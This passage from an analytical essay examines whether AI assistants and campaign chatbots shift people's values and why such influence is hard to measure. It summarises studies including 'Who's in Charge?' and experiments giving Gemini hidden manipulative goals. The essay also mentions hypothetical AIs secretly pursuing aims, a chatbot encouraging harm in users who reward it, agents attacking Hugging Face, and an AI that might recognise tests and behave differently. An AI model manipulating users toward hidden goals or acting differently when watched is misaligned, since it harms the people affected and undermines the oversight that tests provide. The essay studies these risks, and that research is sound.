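| Ace Parsi, candidate for Congress in West Virginia | 23,000 texts | about 400 | 1.7% |
| Vector Political, by July | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 | 0.8 to 1.2% |
| Vector Political, later in the campaign | over 3 million texts | over 35,000 | about 1.2% |
| Defend Our Courts, in a Wisconsin court election | texts to over 1.1 million people | over 10,000 | about 0.9% |

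Tadepalli cites the 1.7% and adds that 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed for an hour or more. In the CBS News report, the first figure comes from Parsi's campaign, and the second is a claim by Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, which sells the service. Santalucia had earlier told reporters that 5 to 10% of people respond, which is hard to reconcile with his firm's own totals. The firm may send several texts to each person, or many of the responses may be too short to count as conversations.

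Taking Tadepalli's figures as they stand, the average effect on everyone a campaign contacts is

average shift = share who reply × share who stay × shift among those who stay

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI moved people by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. If 1.7% of people reply and 10% of those stay, the average shift across everyone is 0.017 × 0.10 × 13, or about 0.02 points. If 20% stay, it is about 0.04 points.

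An hour is probably too strict a requirement, since the median conversation in those experiments lasted 14 minutes. If everyone who replied moved 13 points, the average shift would be 0.22 points. Santalucia's most generous figures, with 10% replying and 20% of those staying, give 0.26. Other corrections make the effect smaller. The 13 points are for attitudes to policies, and people seem more attached to candidates. CBS News describes a study of the 2024 presidential election in which pro-Harris chatbots moved Trump supporters by nearly 4 points and pro-Trump chatbots moved Harris supporters by 2.3. The effect also fades. Hackenburg and colleagues still found a shift of 1.9 points after several months, which would make the average shift 0.003 to 0.006 points.

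An average effect this small could still matter in a very close race, but it would not change what a society values. Out of a million people contacted, 1,700 to 3,400 would have a long conversation. If one in ten of them changed their vote, that would be 170 to 340 votes.

### What the midterms can show

Campaigns also used AI to make advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in the 2024 elections, according to NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026). The group's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) put the running total for 2026 at $19.7 million in May. The total later passed $187 million for nearly 300 ads, and Republicans and their supporters accounted for over 90% of the spending, according to UA.News' *More than $187 million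 spent on AI political ads in the US*. The group thinks it missed some ads because most carry no label.

Tadepalli reasons that if this had worked, Republicans would have gained support late in the campaign, and the polls would have partly missed it. Republicans would then have done better than their polls, but they did worse.

He is right about the polls. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) finds that the polls understated the Democratic margin in 26 of 27 races for governor and the Senate. The average error was about 4 points, and 4.7 in the national House vote. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) puts the average error at 3.5 points, compared with a typical 2.8 since 1998.

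However, we can learn very little about AI from these errors. The typical error is about 70 times the largest shift implied by Tadepalli's reply figures. Suppose AI messages won Republicans half a point in the last week. Without them, Democrats would have beaten their polls by 4.5 points instead of 4, and nobody could have detected the difference. Any persuasion in the summer would already have been reflected in the autumn polls, so comparing those polls with the result wouldn't reveal it.

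The polls may also have been wrong for reasons unrelated to persuasion. Morris thinks pollsters mostly reached the right people but misjudged which of them would vote. Pew says it is far too early to tell. According to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026), pro-Republican ad spending also dropped considerably late in the Georgia and North Carolina Senate races, where the polls then missed by almost 9 points.

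The ads also used a different kind of persuasion from the experiments. Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), written by the Wesleyan researchers, describes fake videos of politicians, a fake Anthony Fauci running around a state fair with a huge syringe, and fairly ordinary ads with retouched pictures. None of these can answer a voter's questions or reply with dozens of facts. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republican strategists also used AI to simulate how voters would react to events, but this only helps a campaign choose its message and doesn't persuade anyone by itself. And $187 million over the whole campaign is less than the $267 million spent on ads for Republican Senate candidates in two weeks of autumn.

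Both sides can use AI, and the side that spends most on AI video may not be the side that uses AI chatbots. Parsi is a Democrat, and Vector works for Democrats. Given the reply rates, their chatbots almost certainly didn't produce the Democrats' unexpectedly large win, though by Tadepalli's reasoning the win could be taken as evidence that they worked. If two campaigns persuade equally well, each may change many minds without changing the overall result. At most, the election makes it unlikely that Republican AI ads had a large effect that nothing offset.

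Tadepalli's other main evidence comes from OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. He notes that none of the five operations it covered scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Many operations used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is better evidence than the election that generating text easily doesn't by itself attract an audience. But the report is from 2024, when models were weaker, and OpenAI can only describe operations that it catches.

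### People who come to the AI

An AI that wanted to spread a taste for red stripes could wait for a parent to ask how to decorate a nursery, without having to text strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. These users start the conversations themselves and many come back, so exposure isn't scarce. Many more people see AI answers through search engines. Campaigns & Elections' *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant* cites a Pew finding that 79% of Americans under 30 see AI summaries at least occasionally when they search.

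An assistant with so many users could match the campaign chatbots with a tiny effect on each user. If half the public uses it, moving each user by 0.08 points moves the public average by 0.04 points. No persuasion experiment so far could have detected a shift of 0.08 points.

One assistant also tends to give everyone much the same answer. In the 2025 election for governor of New Jersey, the Campaigns & Elections writer asked Google's AI what the Republican, Jack Ciattarelli, would do about healthcare. The answer drew on sources including a union federation and Planned Parenthood, both of which had endorsed his opponent. It didn't cite Ciattarelli's website, though the site had a clear section on each issue. Other voters who asked at the time may well have got a similar answer. Candidates can't buy a reply inside the assistant's answer, as they can buy an ad to respond to an opponent's ad.

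Candidates can still try to influence what chatbots say. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes research on the Georgia Senate race, which found that AI systems repeatedly cited the Democrat's website because its pages were detailed and clearly labelled. If both parties learn to write for chatbots, some of the lean in their answers may disappear.

An assistant's lean can also change from month to month. Fortune (2025) reports on a study of 16 million chatbot answers about the 2024 presidential election. The traits that chatbots associated with each candidate shifted over time, possibly in response to the news. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the candidate, Biden's scores fell for almost every adjective except "incompetent". If a lean keeps changing direction, its effects would partly cancel out.

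How much a steady push would add up to depends on how quickly each push fades. Suppose an assistant moves its users by 0.1 points every month, always the same way, and a share r of the accumulated effect survives from one month to the next. The total then approaches

0.1 ÷ (1 − r)

In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, about a seventh of the effect remained after roughly ten months. If the effect faded at a constant rate, r is about 0.82 and the total levels off just below 0.6 points. If instead most of each push's effect fades quickly and the remaining seventh is permanent, ten years of pushes leave about 1.7 points, and the total keeps growing. Both figures assume that the hundredth push works as well as the first, but it might not, because someone who has heard an argument many times may have nothing left to learn from it.

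### When people become more alike

A shared push should make AI users more similar to one another, but it may not change their average view. If half of a population rates a policy 30 and the other half rates it 70, and everyone moves to 50, the average is still 50 even though the disagreement has disappeared.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) cite several studies that found a loss of variety in groups of AI users, including experiments in which people's opinions became less diverse. But they also point out that such experiments often use artificial tasks, such as sorting images into two classes. Convergence in writing is even weaker evidence that values are converging, because people can write similar job applications while disagreeing about politics, religion and how to live. A similar question, whether recommender systems trap people in echo chambers, also remains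 unsettled after years of research, according to reviews that Qiu and colleagues cite.

The lock-in hypothesis is one explanation of how convergence might reinforce itself. Language models learn from what people write and from which answers people prefer. People then adopt some of what the models tell them, and the next models learn from those people. Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in" for a state in which one set of ideas, values or beliefs permanently dominates while the alternatives fade.

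The mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. In each round, everyone takes a new measurement, which contains some random error. The people tell the AI what they believe, the AI combines their beliefs into one estimate, and the people use it to revise their own. The AI weights each person's belief by λ₁, and each person weights the AI's by λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and a lower weight means discounting it.

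The trouble is that people and AI treat each other as independent sources. If a woman tells the AI that the answer is 7, and its next estimate moves toward 7, she takes this as confirmation, although part of what she is hearing is her own opinion. Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by

g = (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If g is below 1, the echoes fade and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. If g is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially and outweigh the new measurements, which arrive at a steady rate. After 50 trips, the echo of first-round evidence has about 117 times its original weight if g is 1.1, and half a percent of it if g is 0.9. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the truth when g is above 1. In 15 numerical runs with g = 1.1, every group became confident of a false number.

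Whether g passes 1 in a large group depends on how much weight the AI gives each person as the group grows. With 100 people and one AI, g passes 1 as soon as both weights are above 0.1. If the weights stayed that high for a service with hundreds of millions of users, lock-in would seem almost unavoidable. But if the AI treats the average of all its users as one person's opinion, λ₁ is 1 ÷ (N − 1), so g equals λ₂, and lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that large groups don't automatically meet their condition, since people give each member of a large group less weight. They also say that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data work against lock-in. Their example leaves out conversations between people.

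The model describes beliefs that can be true or false, so it fits values less well. The danger could be greater for values in one respect, because new measurements can correct a false belief about a number, but no measurement can show whether red stripes are beautiful. If an AI introduced a small preference for stripes into the loop early on, later AI models could learn it from people as if those people had developed it on their own. This is a more precise version of the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ideas will spread because AI systems repeat them easily.

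### A simulation and some real messages

Qiu and colleagues next ran a simulation in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions on a topic from r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an authority that everyone believed to be an expert, but that only read the 100 opinions and broadcast a summary. Each simulated person then revised their view according to a level of trust that the researchers had assigned. In a run about Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's decision not to retire, opinions began in two separate camps but had almost all converged after 200 rounds.

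This shows that the loop can work through language as well as numbers. But the result follows largely from the design, because a group that defers to a summary of its own opinions will tend to move toward it. One hundred copies of the same small model probably respond more uniformly than 100 people would. Real people also hear from friends, opponents and newspapers between consultations.

The researchers tested the hypothesis on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with GPT models, by measuring the variety of concepts in the users' messages. If the hypothesis is right, variety should fall when a new version trained on newer human data is released, because that version repeats people's recent opinions back to them. They found sudden, lasting drops after such releases, which they call the first real-world evidence for the loop. In some cases, however, variety rose over time,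 perhaps because people were finding more uses for the models.

The drops are consistent with the lock-in hypothesis, but they could have other causes. Messages to a chatbot are usually requests, and people's requests can become more similar even if their beliefs don't. Users may have learned which wording a new version handles best, or started using it for the few tasks at which it had improved. A release may also attract different users, which could look like a change in existing users unless the analysis follows the same individuals.

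### Evidence that could decide the matter

If the sceptics are right about general-purpose assistants as well as campaigns, people who use an assistant for years should hold about the same range of opinions as they would have without one. If their opponents are right about slow drift, these people should move toward their own assistant's lean and become more alike, and both changes should grow over time.

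An AI company could test this by giving a new model to a random half of its users, say, a year before the rest, and surveying both halves on topics where the new and old models' answers lean differently. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, the company would need to survey about 56,500 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point shift. Asking everyone the same questions beforehand could cut this to about 20,000 if people's earlier and later answers were strongly correlated (0.8). AI companies have more than enough users for this, but they may not want to learn, or publish, that their products shift users' opinions.

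Randomizing individuals can understate the total effect, because people who have the new model talk to people who don't, and opinions may change in both groups. An effect on a whole society includes this spread from person to person. Researchers could capture more of it by giving the model to some towns before others, but randomizing 40 towns would give a much less precise estimate than randomizing tens of thousands of individuals.

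Long-running panels, which ask the same people the same questions every year, could track changes too slow for any company to wait for. Pew expects panel surveys to help show how much of the 2026 election result came from people changing their votes and how much from changes in who voted. A panel that also recorded which assistant each person used, and how often, could check whether the answers of people using different assistants diverged over time. Because people choose their assistants, some of that divergence might come from differences that already existed. The most convincing panel would therefore include people whose access to an assistant depended on chance, such as when their employer or school happened to adopt one.

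## Why influence on values is hard to detect and measure

An AI that breaks into web servers to put red stripes beside every X leaves traces. Server logs record the break-in, the pages look wrong, and their owners complain. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators could count the agents involved and the messages they exchanged. A careful intruder may delete the logs, but investigators can still look for a specific event, and usually someone has lost something.

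An AI that persuades people to love stripes leaves records, since companies usually store conversations for a while. But every one of those conversations could look normal, and the people it persuaded no longer want anything they lost. An investigator would have plenty of text but no easy way to tell which conversations changed anyone's values.

### No untouched population

Suppose a survey in 2035 finds that 25-year-olds care more about achievement than 25-year-olds did in 2020. Nearly all of them have used AI assistants since school, but they also grew up with different jobs, rents and parents from the 2020 group, so the survey alone can't show what caused the change. Researchers could compare them with people who never used an assistant, but those people will be few and unusual, and their friends, teachers and newspapers will use AI. If assistants raised their users' scores by 6 points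 and raised everyone else's by 4 points through the people around them, the comparison would show an effect of only 2 points.

In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues object to detecting manipulation by comparing people with their earlier selves, because people also change for other reasons, and many changes are good, as when a news feed keeps a reader informed. They describe an alternative that Carroll and other co-authors developed in 2022 for recommender systems. It estimates how a user's preferences would have shifted without the recommender. Suppose a user's interest in politics rises from 40 to 55 during an election year, and the estimate is that it would have reached 50 anyway. The recommender's estimated effect is then 5 points rather than the full 15. But if the estimate could be wrong by 5 points in either direction, the true effect could be anything from 0 to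 10.

Estimating how much an AI system has changed people's values requires data on people it hasn't influenced, or has influenced in different ways. A recommender company can get some of this data by showing users different content. Getting it is harder for an assistant that a person's school, employer and friends all use, because the assistant may influence that person through them. Researchers also have to decide what would have happened without the AI. A teenager with no chatbot might have asked his mother, searched the web or kept the question to himself, and each could have left him with different values.

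### People who approve of the change

A hypothetical nurse has talked to an assistant every evening for two years. She used to spend her weekends looking after an elderly aunt, and now thinks she owes her aunt less and herself more. She says the assistant helped her stop feeling guilty. Her family may have been taking advantage of her, and she finally saw it. Or the assistant may have kept taking her side because users rate such replies highly. Her account can't show which explanation is right, because she would sincerely say the same thing in both cases.

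People may also fail to notice influence. The researchers in the Hong Kong experiment on moral ratings inferred this about their participants. Asking people directly isn't reliable. Carroll and colleagues point out that people can be mistaken about how a system behaves, and that asking whether it changed them can prompt them to say yes.

If researchers had asked the nurse at the start which changes she would welcome and which she would consider a loss, they could compare her answers with what happened. The comparison would reveal a conflict between her earlier and later values, but it wouldn't show which of them should count.

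### Messages that are harmless one at a time

Students often ask assistants about careers. An answer can begin with what a job pays or with how it helps other people, and both can be true and useful. If an assistant begins with pay 55% of the time, nobody could detect that tilt from a single answer. But an auditor who collected about 780 answers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from an even split, and a company could generate that many quickly.

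Better measurement can therefore greatly reduce this obstacle, if auditors know which lean to look for. An auditor who tests an unbiased assistant for 1,000 possible leans at the usual 5% significance level should expect about 50 false alarms. She can reduce that number by setting a stricter threshold, but she would then need more answers to detect a real lean as reliably.

Averages can also hide influence on particular people. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, a therapy chatbot encouraged harm only in the 2% of users who rewarded it, so an audit that pooled all users could easily have missed the behavior. Even an auditor who finds a slant in a chatbot's answers still has to show that it changed what anyone values.

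### Causes that are years old

An assistant's influence on a person's values may not affect his decisions until years later, when the evidence has probably gone. For example, a 15-year-old might spend a year asking an assistant what makes a life worthwhile, then at 27 turn down a job near his family for a better-paid one abroad. By then, the developer will have replaced the model many times and may have deleted the conversations, and he will have had hundreds of other influences. Theft from a bank account is easier to trace because the transfer and the loss appear in the same records.

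Deleted records already limit research. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, examined changes over a year. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the study had to track those changes in conversations that users had rated, which the company keeps for longer.

Tests before release also miss slow effects. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model's most dangerous abilities before first releasing the model to outsiders. An effect that takes a year of daily use to develop would appear only after the release. Researchers could find it by following people for years, but the model might be obsolete by then. The obstacles are mainly time and money, since a long delay doesn't make an effect impossible to measure.

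### The same words as help or steering

Influence on values is hard to detect because an assistant can give the same reply for different reasons. Suppose a woman describes a quarrel with her husband, and her assistant replies that she deserves better. The assistant may be responding to what she said, repeating a phrase common in its training text, or working toward a separation because people who live alone talk to it more.

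Carroll and colleagues discuss several definitions of intent in an AI. Under one, an AI intends an action if it took the action, had alternatives, and expected none of them to serve its objective better. To apply this to the quarrel, an investigator would need to know what the assistant expected the woman to do and what it counted as success. Language models don't store either in a form that people can easily read. Researchers have made some progress at looking inside models, such as finding evidence that a model trained only on transcripts of a board game had learned to represent the board. A plan for someone's marriage would probably be much harder to recognize.

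Another approach is to change the situation and see how the AI responds. Suppose a tester tells the assistant that this woman becomes more loyal to her husband whenever anyone criticizes him. If the assistant's goal is for the couple to separate, it might start praising the husband. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when a system adapts in a way that maintains its influence over a person, its behaviour seems planned. This test needs no access to the model's inner workings, but a capable AI might recognize the test and behave differently. The test would also miss unplanned influence.

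### What 1.5 million conversations showed

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by researchers from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, is the first large-scale search for such effects in real use. It analyzed about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values.

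Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It could distort her value judgment by pressuring her to put economic needs above the forest, although she cares more about the forest. Or it could distort her action by writing a public comment for her that doesn't express her position.

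Transcripts rarely reveal a person's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this potential to the position of a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes how patients understand their health. Whether this disempowers a patient depends on how the doctor uses that position.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgments, "mild" includes a user who occasionally asks for the AI's view on a question of values, while "severe" means the user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI. Where the potential was moderate or severe, the larger model also checked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such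 as regret.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments | between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs of actual distortion of beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs of actual distortion of actions | 0.018% |
| Signs of actual distortion of value judgments | none found |

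These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The potential was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

In conversations with at least moderate potential to distort the user's value judgments, the AI often judged other people based only on the user's account. For example, it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. Nearly all of these users had asked for a judgment, and few disputed it.

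The study found no actual distortion of value judgments, but its method could detect such distortion only if users recognized it and said so in the same conversation. Someone who had fully adopted new values would have nothing to regret, so the method is better at detecting influence on values that partly failed than influence that succeeded. The researchers warn against treating the result as evidence that no distortion occurred.

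The researchers looked for trends in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Personal topics became more common over the year, but this can't explain the whole rise, because the share also increased within those topics. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any single cause. It roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but users may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings. If better models make fewer mistakes, for example, fewer people will leave ratings to complain, and personal conversations will make up more of the rated conversations.

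A thumbs-up is poor evidence that a conversation left someone's judgment intact. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Their ratings were well below average where the model found signs of actually distorted value judgments or actions, but these signs often included regret, so the low ratings are unsurprising.

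Such ratings could push models toward disempowering replies if companies trained on them directly. The researchers also tested a preference model that Anthropic uses to score replies during training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies and had the preference model choose the best of up to 32 replies to each. Its choices were about as disempowering as replies picked without it.

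### How far to trust the grades

Opus's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a mild conversation graded as moderate still counts as agreement. Small errors also matter when the thing measured is rare. The model graded about 76 conversations in every 100,000 as having severe potential to distort beliefs. If it wrongly gave this grade to one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 50 of those 76 would be false alarms. The researchers say their results show broad patterns and aren't precise estimates.

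Even with better grading, a transcript shows only one conversation. It may contain the AI's verdict on a user's partner, but not what the user did afterward, whether her friends agreed, or whether she had heard the same verdict in many earlier conversations. *Who's in Charge?* argues that such effects could compound. If she leaves her partner because of a judgment that wasn't really hers, her new life will reflect that judgment, and over time she may drift further from what she values. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to link conversations over months and interview the people involved.

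The study also covers only one company's assistant, and that company's own models did the grading. Outsiders need permission from a system's owner to do such research, and Carroll and colleagues note that owners seldom give it because the findings might damage their reputation. Anthropic's researchers published their grading instructions, so other companies could repeat the analysis on their own conversations.

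### Choosing the target in advance

Randomly assigning who talks to the AI can solve the baseline problem for short-term effects. It also helps to state beforehand which change to look for. If researchers test 19 values at the usual 5% significance level, and the AI affects none of them, they still have about a 62% chance of finding at least one apparent shift, assuming the tests are independent.

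Akbulut and colleagues did both in nine experiments in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, getting people to put more money in a riskier fund, or promoting one of two invented food supplements. They instructed one version to use manipulative techniques and another not to deceive. A control group read cards that were also one-sided, so the experiments measured what a conversation added to one-sided reading.

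A second AI searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the version given only a goal. Yet the two versions were about equally successful at changing people's views and behaviour on policy. In the finance experiments, the instruction to manipulate made a clear difference on only one of four measures. In the health experiments, the version given only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

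Appeals to fear and guilt tended to go with less persuasion, while disparaging outsiders and casting doubt on people's surroundings tended to go with more. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for how many they tested. The AI may have appealed to guilt mainly when people were already resisting. Still, counting manipulative phrases is an unreliable way to predict how much an AI will change people. None of the eight cues covers leaving out relevant facts, so an AI could score zero while giving calm, true and completely one-sided answers.

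The results also varied by country. India differed significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may be a poor guide to results in another.

Because researchers chose the target in advance, these experiments show what the AI could do when given a goal, but not which way an ordinary assistant would steer people without being given one. The experiments also lasted a single session and measured opinions and choices, not values.

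### Simulated people

Simulated people seem to avoid most of these difficulties. Researchers can run thousands of conversations overnight without harming anyone. They can also reset a simulated person and rerun the same year without the AI, which gives them a baseline that no real person can provide.

Experiments on simulated people are informative only to the extent that the simulation responds as real people would. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested how well language models persuade other language models and found that recent reasoning models were much better at it than earlier ones. But a model playing a person has no friends to consult and nothing to lose by changing its answer, and its developers have usually trained it to be agreeable. If its stated support for a policy moves from 30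 to 70, the change may only reflect that agreeableness. A high success rate may therefore result more from the target's readiness to change its answer than from the persuader's skill.

Simulated people can change the persuader's behaviour too. Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative cues more often in conversations with simulated people than in those with real participants, probably because the simulated people responded differently. Liu and colleagues report a training method that reduced shifts in models' opinions by up to 62.36%. This may help protect AI systems from other AIs, but people can't be retrained this way.

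Simulations are more useful for finding out whether an AI tries to influence people, because an attempt counts whether or not it would convince anyone, so it matters less that the listener isn't real. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organization FAR.AI, measures how often models attempt persuasion when asked. In August 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models did so almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics, and less often on clearly harmful ones. In later tests, GPT and Claude models improved, while Gemini got worse.

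### Where developers set the bar

AI companies also have to decide how much influence is too much. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The addition covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The company made this a critical capability level, its term for an ability that could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Google DeepMind (2026) still called the level exploratory in March.

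The April 2026 version of the framework still classifies manipulation as misuse, meaning harm that people do with a model. Grace's AI, which promotes stripes for reasons of its own, doesn't fit this category, and neither does an assistant that shifts values by accident. A separate part of the framework covers misaligned models, but it focuses on stealth, awareness of their situation, and AI research. The new version also introduced lower "tracked" levels for some risks, so that Google DeepMind can respond before an ability becomes critical, but there are none for manipulation.

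A company can still release a model that reaches the critical level if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It may consider what other companies' models can already do, since one more similar model may add little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, they could all release highly manipulative models, each adding only a little to the total risk. The outside assessment *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version of the framework an improvement but says it still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

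OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its tracked risk categories in April 2025. Persuasion was one of the original categories in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests for severe risks. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating misuse. These measures can catch a customer who runs a propaganda campaign, but are unlikely to catch a slow change in what ordinary users value, because no customer is breaking a rule.

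### What EU law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act sets a legal limit. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans certain AI systems that manipulate people. A violation has several parts:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
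- As a result, someone takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A chatbot that tricks a lonely man into handing over his savings could meet all of these conditions, but an assistant that gradually teaches a city to love red stripes probably meets none. It may tell no lies, there may be no single decision to point to, and people who enjoy their striped walls haven't obviously suffered significant harm. A prosecutor would also need to show what people would have decided without the influence, so the baseline problem applies here too.

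Under the law, a distorting effect is enough even if distortion wasn't the objective. But the word "purposefully" may still make the ban hard to apply to techniques a model picked up in training without anyone's knowledge.

Experiments can't easily supply the missing evidence of harm. Akbulut and colleagues used small stakes and invented products in their experiments because causing participants real harm would be unethical. They also suggest that low-level harm to individuals could add up to large-scale harm to society. It is unclear how the ban would apply to a system that harmed each of 50 million people slightly.

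### What better measurement would leave open

If researchers could run a country twice, once with AI assistants and once without, they might find after ten years that people in the version with assistants cared somewhat more about independence and somewhat less about tradition. The version without assistants would be a perfect baseline, so with complete records the researchers would know exactly how much of the change the assistants had caused.

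People could still disagree about whether anyone had been wronged, because the size of the effect doesn't settle whose values to judge it by, or how much control people need over a change for it to be legitimate. Even if researchers could also read the assistants' plans, they would need to agree on what manipulation is. One philosopher whom Carroll and colleagues cite argues that a person can manipulate others without being aware that he intends to, if he pursues some aim and is reckless about how he achieves it. By that standard, an assistant that sought only high ratings might count as manipulative even if it had no plan to change anyone.

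No one can rerun a country's history without AI to see how its people's values would have differed, but researchers can still record what people value while some have barely used AI. They can also ask people which changes to their values they would welcome and which they would resent. This has to happen soon, because researchers in 2035 won't be able to reconstruct the answers from people's memories.
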